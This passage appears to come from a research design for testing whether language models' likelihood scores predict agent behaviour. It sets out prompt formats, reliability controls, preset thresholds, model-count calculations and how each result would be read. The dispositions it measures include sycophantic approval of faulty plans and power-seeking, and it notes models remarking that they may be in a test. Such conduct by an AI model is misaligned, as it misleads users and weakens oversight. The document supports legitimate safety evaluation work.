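- For the likelihood score, the model reads the facts and the request in a paragraph, followed by the options "approve" and "send back". The group reads both probabilities, swaps the options and averages.
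- For free text, the model reads the same paragraph and writes what it would do and why. People who don't know which model wrote the reply, or what the other tests found, mark the decision.
- For behaviour, the model receives the same paragraph and has tools to inspect the plan, approve it or send it back. Software records which it does.

The request should stay the same because an agent that approves a plan when told to may be obedient rather than sycophantic. For models that reason before they answer, the group samples the reasoning first, then reads the answer probabilities that follow and averages them over the samples.

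In real work, an agent rarely gets all the relevant facts in one message. The group can give some of the models another agent test, with the facts scattered through files and emails. If likelihood scores predict behaviour when the facts are in the message but not when they are scattered, the models are probably failing to find or notice them. This would test Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection directly.

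With 40 situations per disposition and two versions of each situation, every model gets 240 prompts per format. Collecting five written replies and five agent runs for each prompt gives 1,200 replies and 1,200 runs per model.

### Reliability and controls

The design produces nine scores per model, and the group needs to know how reliable each one is. Suppose that, on average, agents approve 25% of the faulty plans that the user praises and 10% of other faulty plans, and that the true gap between these rates has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across models. The reliability of the sycophancy score would then be about 0.48 with one run per prompt and about 0.82 with five.

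Those figures account only for random variation between runs. A model may also give in on databases but not on hiring decisions, so the models would rank differently on a new set of situations. To account for this too, the group randomly splits the 40 situations into two halves, correlates the models' scores on one half with their scores on the other, and adjusts the correlation to reflect the full set.

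The same halves can be used to test convergence. Likelihood scores and behaviour from the same 40 situations may agree because of some quirk in those situations, but a tester will use the scores to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has run. The group should therefore also correlate likelihood scores from one half with behaviour in the other.

Every prompt gets its own conversation, because answering questions about a behaviour can change the behaviour that follows. The system prompt and temperature stay the same in all three formats. The group runs the prompts in random order and mixes the formats over the same days, because a provider could otherwise update a model between the chat tests and the agent tests. Alexander and Kling's two newest models were available only under undated names, so runs a week apart may have reached different models. The group should also record, for each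 format, how often a model mentions that it may be in a test.

### Thresholds set in advance

Nine scores give 36 correlations, and a researcher who sees them before setting a standard can usually find one that the favoured test meets. Alexander and Kling guarded against this by posting their predictions in a dated public record before their second round. Lin recommends also fixing in advance the unit of analysis (the model, in this design), the rule for when to stop collecting data and the correction for multiple tests.

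The thresholds below are judgement calls, and another group could defend different ones:

| Claim about the likelihood test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The comparison is worth interpreting | Reliability of at least 0.70 for both scores |
| It ranks models by their behaviour | The 95% confidence interval for its correlation with behaviour lies wholly above 0.30 |
| It measures this disposition in particular | That correlation is significantly higher than those between different dispositions in the same format |
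| It finds the situations where a model misbehaves | Given one situation where the agent misbehaved and one where it didn't, it gives the first a higher score at least 70% of the time |
| It estimates how often a model misbehaves | Its predictions for models not used to calibrate it are within 5 percentage points on average |

A correlation of 0.30 means one score accounts for 9% of the variation in the other. A test that might do no better is hardly worth using to choose a model.

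### How many models the study needs

Suppose the true correlation between likelihood scores and behaviour is 0.70. With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.82, the group should expect to observe about 0.60. To have an 80% chance of getting an interval wholly above 0.30, it needs

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / (*z*(0.60) − *z*(0.30)))²

where *z*(*r*) = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), a standard transformation that makes the errors in correlations easier to handle. Here *z*(0.60) is 0.693 and *z*(0.30) is 0.310, so *n* is about 57 models. If the group ran each agent prompt only once, the expected correlation would fall to 0.46 and the number of models would rise to about 226. Extra runs are a bargain by comparison.

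Testing three dispositions makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the number of models needed from 57 to about 75. Showing that the tests distinguish between dispositions is harder. If sycophancy and power-seeking correlate at 0.30 within one format, and other correlations are lower still, a study needs about 105 models for an 80% chance of showing that a correlation of 0.60 for the same disposition across formats is significantly higher.

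These are numbers of independent models. When each family contributes *m* models, a rough correction is

effective number = number of models / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *f*₁ × *f*₂)

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of the variation in each score that come from differences between families. Suppose both are 0.5, and the group tests five models from each of 31 families, the number that Desai and colleagues covered. The 155 models are then worth about 78 independent ones. That is enough to test convergence, but it gives only about a two-thirds chance of passing any one of the comparisons for discrimination. Adding more models from the same families could never take the effective number above 124. New families are worth much more, although many small developers build on other companies' models, so a new name isn't always a new family.

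The 155 models would need 186,000 agent runs, which would cost $18,600 at an assumed 10 cents per run, or $186,000 at $1. A large laboratory or a government institute could afford either, but most university groups probably couldn't afford the higher figure. They could still measure one disposition in all three formats, which would test convergent but not discriminant validity.

### What each result would allow

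The conclusions a user can draw from the test that is easier to run depend on which thresholds it passes, and they apply only to situations like those in the study.

| Result | What a user of the likelihood test could conclude |
|---|---|
| It passes every threshold | It can replace most agent runs for this disposition, with occasional runs to check that it still works on new models |
| It ranks models correctly but gets the rates wrong | A model with a clearly lower score is probably the safer choice, but the score doesn't say how often either model will misbehave |
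| It ranks families correctly but not the models within a family | It can help to choose between developers, but not to decide whether an update is an improvement |
| It finds risky situations within each model but doesn't rank models | It can show where to aim agent tests of one model, but can't compare that model with another |
| It agrees with written replies but not with behaviour | It can predict what a model will advise in chat, and is no evidence about what the model will do with tools |
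| It agrees with behaviour only when the agent receives all the facts | It can predict the agent's decision once the agent knows the facts, so the user must test separately whether the agent finds them |
| It agrees with behaviour, but different dispositions correlate just as strongly | It may identify models that behave worse in general, but the user shouldn't call the score "sycophancy" |
| Different dispositions correlate strongly within each format, and nothing correlates between formats | The score mostly reflects how a model handles that format, so the user should not rely on it for any of the three dispositions |
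| Both scores are reliable and the interval for their correlation lies close to zero | It measures something other than the agent's behaviour, and only agent runs will do |
| Either score is unreliable, or the interval is wide | Nothing yet, including that the test has failed |
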